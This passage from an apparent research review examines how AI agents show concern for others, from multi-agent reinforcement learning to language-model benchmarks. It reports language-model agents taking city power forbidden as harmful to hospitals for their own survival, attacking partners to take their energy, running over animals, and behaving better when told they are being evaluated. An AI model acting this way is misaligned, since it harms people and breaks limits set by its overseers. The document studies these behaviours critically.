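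Researchers sometimes use these games without the unfamiliar co-players, so their results don't show whether the agents would help a stranger. Toledo and Prorok (2024), in *CoDreamer*, trained communicating agents on Daycare and three other Melting Pot games, but left out the test scenarios because they were studying cooperation among agents that had trained together. They gave every agent the sum of all the rewards, so the parent earned a point whenever the child did and had a coupling weight of 1 built in. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents only with the co-players they had trained with, using versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

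### Being ahead and being behind

When selfish agents fail in these games, researchers often add a social term to the reward. Inequity aversion, which made some of Mohamed's agents attack one another in Commons Harvest, adds two penalties:

reward = own reward − B × (how far others are ahead, on average) − A × (how far the agent is ahead of others, on average).

A and B are fixed weights. The program measures who is ahead using a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less.

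Inequity aversion amounts to concern for a partner only while the agent is ahead. With two players and the totals treated as simple rewards, the agent acts as if it had a coupling weight of A/(1 − A) when it is ahead and −B/(1 + B) when it is behind. If A and B are both 0.5, these weights are 1 and −1/3. The agent then values its partner's points as much as its own while it is ahead, but when it is behind, it will give up a point to make its partner lose more than three.

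*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) examines the two penalties separately. In groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large total. The benefit depends on enough of the group having this preference, and it disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalty. The penalty apparently helps because it is immediate, while the harm from a dirty river comes later.

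Even a few agents that disliked being behind could bring about cooperation, because they punished defectors at the time they defected. These agents were more effective in commons games, where the problem is overuse, while agents that disliked being ahead were more effective when someone had to contribute work. A group can therefore become more cooperative because some members are willing to hurt others, and its total return does not show which motive is responsible.

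### Social value orientation and the locked door

Another approach, social value orientation, fixes how an agent trades its own reward against other people's by an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (others' average reward).

The ratio of the two weights, tan φ, corresponds to w. When φ is 0° the agent is selfish, and when it is 45° the agent weights both parts equally.

Mohamed and colleagues added a version of this term to the agents' own reward in Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to every agent standing at it. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 points.

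If two agents are already at the lever, a third that joins them loses 1 point and gives the two agents at the door 10 points each. This raises the average reward of the other four agents by 5, so under the formula above, the third agent should pull the lever once tan φ exceeds 1/5, which happens when φ is above about 11°. But if nobody else is at the lever, pulling it benefits no one, and even a very caring agent has no immediate reason to do it. Agents that care a lot about each other can therefore still fail to help because they cannot coordinate.

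Selfish agents never learned to open the door. Several kinds of agents with a social term reached 17 points, including some that estimated the others' rewards from their own experience. One version that used social value orientation and estimated rewards reached only about half the optimum, because tuning had set its social weight too low for the others' expected gains to outweigh the loss at the lever.

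A designer can also avoid choosing a single weight. In a method called randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), the program draws a new table of weights for each training game and calculates agent i's reward as

T_i1 × r₁ + T_i2 × r₂ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the agents' original rewards. The agents are also partly uncertain about the weights. An agent must therefore learn to act under many different degrees of concern, and to judge from a co-player's behaviour whether it is a friend. If such an agent helps a stranger after training, the experimenter still has to ask which weights it is acting on. It may be treating the stranger as one of the partners whose reward once counted in its own.

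### Who does the cleaning

Concern for the group's total can leave individual members with nothing. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues gave some agents a bonus based on the other agents' average reward, calculated from true rewards. These benevolent agents produced the most apples of any group, 1,530, but the poorest of the five earned nothing throughout the run. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. The bonus depends on the others' average, so it gives an eater no reason to favor a hungry cleaner over an agent that has plenty.

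Agents in the most even group combined inequity aversion with estimates of the others' rewards. Each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and together they produced about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group. Mohamed and colleagues compared the groups by Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero when any agent is left with nothing. The even group scored 270 and the benevolent group 70.

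These inequity-averse agents also judged how well the others were doing by the others' expected future rewards. Without this, an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents that saw true rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. Considering future rewards misled agents that could see only part of the map, so it helps only when an agent has a good view of the others' situation.

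In Escape Room, the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every game, even in groups that reached the highest total reward. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated rewards across games. This made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. The agents began to share the work, but the group's total reward fell because they had no way to agree whose turn it was.

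### Giving without being exploited

An agent that always values others' rewards will go on working for co-players that never contribute. Kong and colleagues tried to prevent this with LASE, a method in which each agent gives away part of its reward and decides separately how much to give each co-player. The giver loses whatever the recipient gains. For each co-player j, the share is

g_j = (Q − Q_expected) / M.

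Q is the agent's estimate of its own future reward given what everyone has just done. Q_expected is the average of these estimates over the actions j might have taken instead, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. M is the difference between the best and worst j could have done for the agent, multiplied by the number of co-players. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

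In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above in which the agent cooperates, Q is 1 if the partner cooperates and −0.2 if it defects. If the agent expected cooperation with probability p, the formula gives a cooperating partner a share of 1 − p. A partner that cooperates when the agent thought it 90% likely to defect gets 90% of its reward, while one that the agent was certain would cooperate gets nothing. Kong and colleagues compare this to the particular pleasure people take in being helped by someone they thought was unkind.

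Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, whereas ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. In Clean Up with four LASE agents, one did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but it received the most gifts from the others. These cleaning and giving patterns come from a single training run, because the agents divided the work differently each time. Kong and colleagues also measured equality on a scale where 1 means equal rewards. The LASE group scored about 0.80, against 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total. Four agents would score 0.50 if two earned equal amounts and two earned nothing.

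To test whether other agents could exploit a LASE agent, Kong and colleagues placed one with a scripted cleaner, a scripted apple-eater and an agent that acted at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the apple-eater. They also placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners. Its gifts encouraged one of the learners to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two learners ate apples. When they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total reward, the group did about equally well, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

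LASE protects well against free riders, but its gifts do not depend on how much the partner needs them. The formula contains only the co-player's effect on the giver, so a starving partner that cannot do anything useful receives nothing. A partner that helps predictably also receives less than one that helps unexpectedly. This method of giving resembles gratitude more than care, and in a food game with a passive partner it would give the agent no reason to pass the food. Because the gifts are shares of reward, they can change a partner's behaviour only if the partner learns from them.

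### Letting selection choose the motive

In all these methods, a designer supplies the social term. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined reinforcement learning with a structured form of natural selection. They built agents from separate modules so that selection could act on more than one level, and reported that individual agents can acquire a bias towards cooperation this way.

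The Coins example shows why the level of selection matters. If the experimenter copies individual agents according to their totals, exploiters spread, because in a mixed pair the exploiter has 75 points and its victim has −25. If the experimenter copies whole pairs instead, cooperators spread, because two cooperators have a combined 100 points, a mixed pair has 50 and two defectors have none. A motive that evolves under group selection is closer to learned concern than a weight set by hand is, but the designer has still chosen to select for the group's success.

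### Borrowing guilt from people

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) takes the strength of a social motive from human data. The data came from an existing experiment in which 40 people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. The participants rated their happiness every few rounds.

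Mehta and Shah estimated how much a bad result for the partner lowered a participant's happiness, depending on who had chosen the lottery. They defined guilt as the extra drop when the participant was responsible, and obtained a guilt weight of 1.118. They then trained pairs of agents to make similar choices, taking turns over 20 rounds. An agent that chose the lottery received, before scaling,

own payoff − guilt weight × max(0, lottery's average payoff − partner's payoff).

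The table shows how often agents with different weights chose the safe option, and the two agents' summed returns per game.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Summed returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118, from human data | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% | |

Agents with the fitted weight came closest to the human rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that measuring the size of a moral signal in people can replace some of the tuning that designers do by hand.

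The data give little support for that number. The guilt weight has a standard error of 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16. The p-value is 0.44, so the result is compatible with no guilt at all. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the weight as a starting assumption. They also trained each kind of agent only once. Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and they tried nothing above 1.118. A somewhat larger weight picked by hand might therefore have matched people even better.

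The units don't match either. The original weight is a change in happiness per bad outcome, while the agent's weight multiplies the partner's shortfall in points. Nothing in the human data implies that the two weights should be equal.

Avoiding guilt is also different from helping the partner. Suppose the safe option pays the partner 5 points and the lottery pays 10 or 30, with an average of 20. The partner does better with the lottery whatever happens. But the penalty measures harm from the lottery's average instead of the safe payoff, so the agent loses 1.118 × 10 points whenever the partner gets 10. An agent with this penalty may turn down bets that would have been good for both.

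### When helping pays

Cooperation in these games often benefits the agent that cooperates, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it is then evidence of concern for the other agent. A sceptic would say it is not, because an agent that spares coins only when its partner retaliates behaves well but cares only about its own total. Agapiou and colleagues describe the trust between two agents defending an orchard as "born of mutual self interest". The focal score makes the problem worse, since the highest-scoring agent would help exactly when helping benefits it and exploit everyone else.

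A motive can benefit the agent that has it and still be concern for another. Natural selection favours a mother bear's protection of her cubs because it spreads her genes. This explains how she came to protect them, but we can't infer from it what she wants. The same applies to the prosocial agents that did best in Clean Up. Their training made them value the group's reward, and this raised their own scores. If we recognised concern only when it left an agent worse off, we would have to deny it to any agent living among partners that return favours.

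This reply is right about motives, but it doesn't help an experimenter who can see only behaviour. We know about the prosocial agents' concern because their designers put it there, and their scores show only that it was useful. If nobody knows an agent's objective, pairing it with the partner in Coins that never retaliates or the co-players in Gift Refinements that never give would provide better evidence, because helping them would lower its focal score.

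## Running the test on language-model agents

The names of actions don't affect how a network learns when it starts from random weights. Yoshida and Man could have renamed their PASS action "poison" and trained the same actor. Names can change a language model's behavior because it has learned from human writing what feeding and poisoning are. It may also be inclined to help before the test begins. Its weights usually stay fixed during the test, so it can adapt only in response to the text it is given. The prompt is therefore part of the simulated environment, and changing one sentence of it may change what is being tested.

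### Tractors, animals, rocks and hay bales

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on a simulated corn harvest. Each model controls two tractors on a grid. When a tractor is at the barn, the model picks a crop to fetch, and an autopilot drives the tractor there. If something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model can drive over it, swerve around it using a little fuel, or leave the pasture using a lot more. A fresh copy of the model makes each of these decisions, with no record of earlier ones.

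The pasture holds nine farm animals, such as pigs and chickens, and nine wild ones, such as boars and opossums. Driving over an animal uses no extra fuel. Swerving used 2 extra units about 73% of the time, none about 22% of the time, and 4 or more otherwise. In the published example, a full tank held 208 units, and every tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

Rocks and hay bales serve as controls. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor, so a model that reads the options correctly should avoid it. All nine models avoided at least 99% of rocks, so misreading the options is unlikely to be why they hit animals. Hitting a hay bale carries no penalty, just like hitting an animal, but a bale has no welfare. A model that avoids animals but hits bales is distinguishing between them, while one that avoids both may just be avoiding damage of any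 kind. *ManagerBench*, which tests whether models will harm people to meet a business goal, has a similar control set in which only objects can be harmed.

Each model played 30 shifts with each of two briefings. In the first, the crew is scored on crops, teamwork and morality, and the designers deliberately leave "morality" undefined. The second, neutral briefing omits the morality criterion and the instruction to behave as a moral agent would. Neither briefing mentions animals. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in its way. The last column shows later runs, discussed below, in which the morality briefing had no "Controls" section.

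| Model | Animals | Hay bales | Animals, neutral briefing | Animals, no Controls section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% | 0.9–1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% | 0.9–1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% | 2.8–4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable | 2.8–3.4% |
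| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% | 3.6–4.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% | no result |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same kill rate, but they treated the bales differently. Terra flattened most bales and almost no animals, while Sol avoided both. Sol's messages to the crew also described animals in the same terms as any other obstruction, so its low kill rate is not evidence that it cares more about a pig than about a bale. GPT-4o mini, which outscored the trained agents in the food-sharing benchmark described earlier, drove over nearly everything except rocks.

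A model that spares an animal may meet it again on the next trip, so Terra faced 712 decisions about animals and GPT-4o mini only 164. Counting each animal only once changes no model's rate by more than 5.5 points.

Some models ran over animals even when swerving had no downside, which is the clearest sign of indifference in the test. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 points. If the models had no preference, all nine would lean the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farm's property, but acknowledge that a model might also see mice and opossums as pests. Either way, the models were weighing something besides the animal's welfare, since being run over harms a boar as much as a pig.

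### Sparing the animal or earning the score

The neutral briefing had a much larger effect than any difference between the better models. Six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave results that can be compared across the two briefings. Without the morality criterion, all six drove over more than 84% of the animals. Sol also spared 99% of hay bales with the criterion and flattened 99% without it.

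The models' written reasoning fits these numbers. With the criterion, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid harming. Without it, the same model at the same spot called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove on.

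The criterion worked only if the model reasoned about it. When Brazilek and colleagues turned reasoning off under the morality briefing, Haiku's kill rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 5.4% to 60.9%. More reasoning lowered the kill rate further for some models. Sonnet 5 killed 20.3% of animals at the lowest reasoning setting and 10.2% at the highest, while Claude Opus 4.8 killed 0.6% at every setting.

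Brazilek and colleagues leave open whether the models spared animals to raise their morality score or because the word "morality" reminded them of a concern they already had. The neighbour's corn provides some evidence, because taking it is theft. Every model took some under both briefings, and the morality criterion made no significant difference. A model trying to raise its morality score should have left the corn alone, and so should one with a general concern to act well. Brazilek and colleagues think the criterion matters mainly where the program presents the harm as an explicit choice, as it does with an animal in the road.

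A third briefing could help separate the explanations by keeping the instruction to behave as a moral agent but removing morality from what is scored. If the animals still survived, the score could not be the reason. The neutral briefing can't show this because it removes both the instruction and the scoring.

### Four lines about driving

The Controls section has four bullet points about moving, fuel, crops and messages. It is left over from an earlier version of the game in which models steered square by square, and it doesn't mention animals. Removing it cut Sonnet 5's kill rate from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7% to about 4%. These changes are far larger than the variation between runs. Three runs of Gemini on one day with the full briefing gave rates from 38.7% to 45.1%, and another six weeks later gave 39.4%.

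Brazilek and colleagues found no single line responsible. Deleting single lines from the full briefing left Gemini's rate at about 31%. Adding any one of the four bullets to the shortened briefing raised it only to between 5.5% and 8.3%. A passage of the same length about the weather and the radio gave 4.8%, so prompt length was not the cause. They suggest that the whole section makes the model answer as a machine operator following rules instead of as a moral agent. The flattening rule appeared in Gemini's reasoning for 54% of its decisions about animals with the section and 32% without it, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that their runs do not establish the cause.

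Even in the shortened version, the designers write elsewhere in the briefing that driving over anything but a rock carries no extra penalty, "exactly as if the tile were empty ground". This is accurate, but a model could take it as a hint that the animals it flattens are scenery.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a moral instruction in a prompt is fragile, particularly since working agents receive prompts that are mostly operating instructions. The results support this but also weaken the benchmark's ranking. Terra and GPT-4o mini stay at opposite ends whichever wording the experimenter uses, but without the Controls section the benchmark no longer distinguishes Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini from one another.

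### Does the model know that it is a test?

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, Brazilek and colleagues changed the morality briefing in two ways and ran 30 shifts with each version.

| Model | Standard briefing | Told that it is an evaluation | Told that animals are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

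Knowing that it was being evaluated roughly halved Sonnet's kill rate, while the change in Haiku's could have been due to chance. When the briefing said the crew was scored on animals, both models spared almost all of them (last column), which shows that they were able to. Evidently neither had previously been acting on the assumption that animals were scored, or its kill rate would already have been close to zero.

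This is less reassuring about Terra and Sol, which did not take this test. Their rates were already below 1% with the standard briefing, which would also be expected if they had guessed what the researchers were measuring. Brazilek and colleagues found no sign of such a guess in the transcripts, but transcripts may not show everything that influences a model.

Hiding the purpose of a test can also distort the results. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) points out that when researchers withhold context from a language model, it has to assume the missing details, and its assumptions may differ between conditions. The study also gave models selfish or prosocial profiles in a game where players decide at each step whether to stop. Models with more prosocial profiles were less likely to stop at each step, so describing a model's character can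 shift its cooperation without any training.

### The price of a detour

Brazilek and colleagues also varied the price of swerving from 1 to 8 units of fuel. They stopped at 8 because a rock costs 10, and above that price hitting the rock would be the cheaper choice. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% at the lowest price to 38.7% at the highest. Between 2 and 8 units, the price quadrupled and the rate about doubled, which gives an elasticity of

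log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

A 1% rise in the price of swerving goes with a rise of about 0.5% in the share of animals killed. Terra's kill rate rose by about 4 percentage points, and it still spared 95% of animals at the highest price. GPT-5 mini's kill rate hardly changed. Across all prices, four of the six models killed significantly more animals as the price rose.

The real sacrifice was small. No tractor ran out of fuel, and Terra brought in more of its own corn than any other model while spending fuel on nearly every detour. But the model could not predict at the time whether it would need the fuel later, so the curve still measures the risk it accepted.

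The animals are passive partners that cannot repay a favour, which rules out one selfish reason for sparing them. But the test is easier in another respect, because the program names the animal and lists the ways to avoid it. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* describes a companion test in which the user's request does not point to any harm to animals, so the model has to consider it unprompted. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. The paper reports that awareness of being tested did not seem to explain low scores on the travel test either.

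Three of *HarvestBench*'s five authors belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that works on making AI more compassionate. The finding that prompts are a poor way to instil values supports the case for that work. The researchers limit bias by counting outcomes with a program and publishing their prompts. They still had to choose a briefing for the main ranking, and they kept the one that produces more deaths because they considered it more realistic. They also report the other results.

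### Sharing or attacking when there is no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models partners that could act. Their simulated world is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. An agent can give energy to another nearby, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

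In long simulations with up to 60 agents and regrowing food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. For a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They repeated the test with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials with at least one attack or gift.

| Model | Attacks | Attacks, "game" added | Shares | Shares, "game" added |
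|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were apparently six trials per condition. By the formula given earlier for clean records, a model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true attack rate as high as 39%. GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the added sentence and in one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text describes the opposite of what its table shows.

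Sharing is also an odd measure of help in this world. Both agents start with the same energy, and if they stay still, each unit given away lengthens the partner's life by one step and shortens the giver's by one. Measured by survival time, a gift is worthwhile only if w exceeds 1, so an agent that keeps its energy may still care a good deal about its partner. Killing the partner transfers all its remaining energy to the attacker, which is worthwhile whenever w is below 1. GPT-4.1 did not kill its partner in any trial. An experimenter could make refusal to share more informative by starting the partner close to death and the actor well fed.

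Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. They take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" condition as a sign that its attacks had been about survival rather than strategy. Another of their tests, in which agents were asked to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, makes this explanation less convincing. If a drive to stay alive caused the attacks, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o fit this pattern, obeying in only a third of trials, though it always obeyed when the path was safe. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked its partner in half the trials, walked into the poison every time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave its energy away, usually refused.

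The models may instead have been acting out a role that the prompt suggested. Masumori and Ikegami did not set survival as a goal, but they told each agent that it could die, listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Changing "attack and kill" to "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests, so that phrase alone was not responsible. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar grid with food, death and attacks, likewise leaves advice on strategy out of the prompt. Such a prompt is still not neutral, because a model can infer from it what kind of story it is in.

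### Taking power from a hospital

Unlike *HarvestBench*, whose rules permit the harm, *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) forbids it in the prompt. Four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses a unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or give power to one another. They can also take 10 units from a city grid, but the prompt describes this as a major ethical violation that harms people by cutting power to hospitals and homes.

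An agent needs 12.5 units to survive. Each agent starts with 30 units at the high resource level and 15 at the medium level, so it can wait. At the low level, each starts with 10, and the battery holds another 10. If each agent draws 2.5 units, all four survive without using the grid.

The researchers ran 11 models ten times at each level. The table shows the average number of times the four agents together took power from the grid, and how many agents survived at the low level.

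| Model | High | Medium | Low | Survival at low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
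| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Scarcity made the worst models worse, but it explains only a small part of their behavior. Even at the low level, one tap per agent is more than enough, so a group never needs more than four taps, but Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36. At the high level, it needed none and still averaged almost 25.

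Some of these taps seem to result from bad arithmetic. In one published log, an agent on turn 5 called 16 units "dangerously low", although that was enough to reach the end. An agent that overestimates its own need differs from one that doesn't mind harming people. Still, this agent knew that the grid served hospitals and was willing to harm people for its own extra safety.

The models that left the grid alone were often unable to keep one another alive. Only 45% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents survived at the low level. If the first two agents at the battery each draw the maximum of 5 units, nothing is left for the others, and half the group dies. Most models never gave power away. To do so, both agents had to take time to travel to a discussion table, and the prompt warned against long negotiations, so the low rate may partly reflect how awkward it was to help in the simulation.

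The people harmed never appear in the simulation, and the agents never see what happens to them. An agent that doesn't use the grid may be concerned for patients or may just be obeying the word "forbidden". A designer could distinguish concern from obedience by including one grid that is forbidden but can be used without harming anyone, and another that is allowed but supplies a hospital.

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the most antisocial models an artificial form of guilt. After an agent tapped the grid, the program added to its next prompts a sentence describing the agent's guilt and its impulse to put things right. The program added a similar sentence about satisfaction when agents gave or received power or gathered at the table. In one version, the agent also kept a memory of its guilt. For comparison, a "prompt-only" version described the same feelings in advance. The table gives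 the average number of taps.

| Model and level | No guilt | Prompt only | Feedback after the act | Feedback and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari's conclusion that feedback works much better than a prompt held for Qwen when power was scarce. For Gemini at the low level, the two were almost equal, and at the high level the prompt did better than feedback without memory in both models. Qwen's 3.9 taps with memory are close to one per agent, as we would expect if guilt begins only after the first tap and then prevents a second.

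The researchers report that agents apologised and offered power to others without being told to. But the added sentence already mentioned an impulse to make amends, and the model's weights never changed. The experiment shows how strongly a well-timed sentence can steer a model, but it does not show that the model acquired a conscience.

Pressure and stated goals also affect behaviour in later studies. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent that faced dismissal if its company kept losing money misbehaved in ways it did not under normal conditions. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's limited budget, and the agent is deactivated when the budget runs out. When the researchers replaced a competitive goal with a cooperative one, agents began donating to reactivate others, sometimes deactivating themselves as a result. These agents helped others to their own detriment,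 but the researchers had asked them to cooperate.

### Training in one world and testing in another

To find out whether a language model can learn care, an experimenter has to train it and then test it in a different environment. No published study appears to have done this with a food or rescue world. The closest is *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026), which trained three models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some received only the game's payoffs. Others also received a moral reward, either for their actions or for the quality of their reasoning as rated by another language model.

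Singh then tested them on 30 short stories, each with four choices, about matters such as bribery and scarce medicine. The score combines harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so a lower score is better.

| Training | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Game payoffs only | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| With moral reward for actions | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
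| With moral reward for reasoning | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

The moral rewards slightly improved the largest model's choices, but the middle-sized model did worse than before training. Llama improved about as much with the game's payoffs alone. With only 30 stories, differences this small are weak evidence. On a separate set of yes-or-no moral questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 78% to 66.5% after moral training, while the other two hardly changed.

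The choice of opponent limits what the models could have learned about care. Singh's opponent always played tit-for-tat, and even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate with such an opponent if it plans ahead. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used more varied partners. A trained model cooperated with cooperators and defected against a player that always defected. This behavior protects the model from exploitation, but it is closer to reciprocity than to care. The tests also used the same games as the training.

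Pretraining can also make it hard to tell what the new training added. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on choices from a "rational" utility function and another on choices from a moral one. Both copies then proposed equal splits in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. An experimenter who tested only the moral copy might have credited its fairness to the moral examples.

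Training on realistic tasks has carried over more widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded models at OpenAI for beneficial behaviour and tested them on more than 50 other benchmarks. The models did better on over 80% of these than models trained with the same amount of computation. Training only on health questions also reduced deception in other areas. But nobody has yet shown that training a model to feed a partner on a grid would have the same effect.
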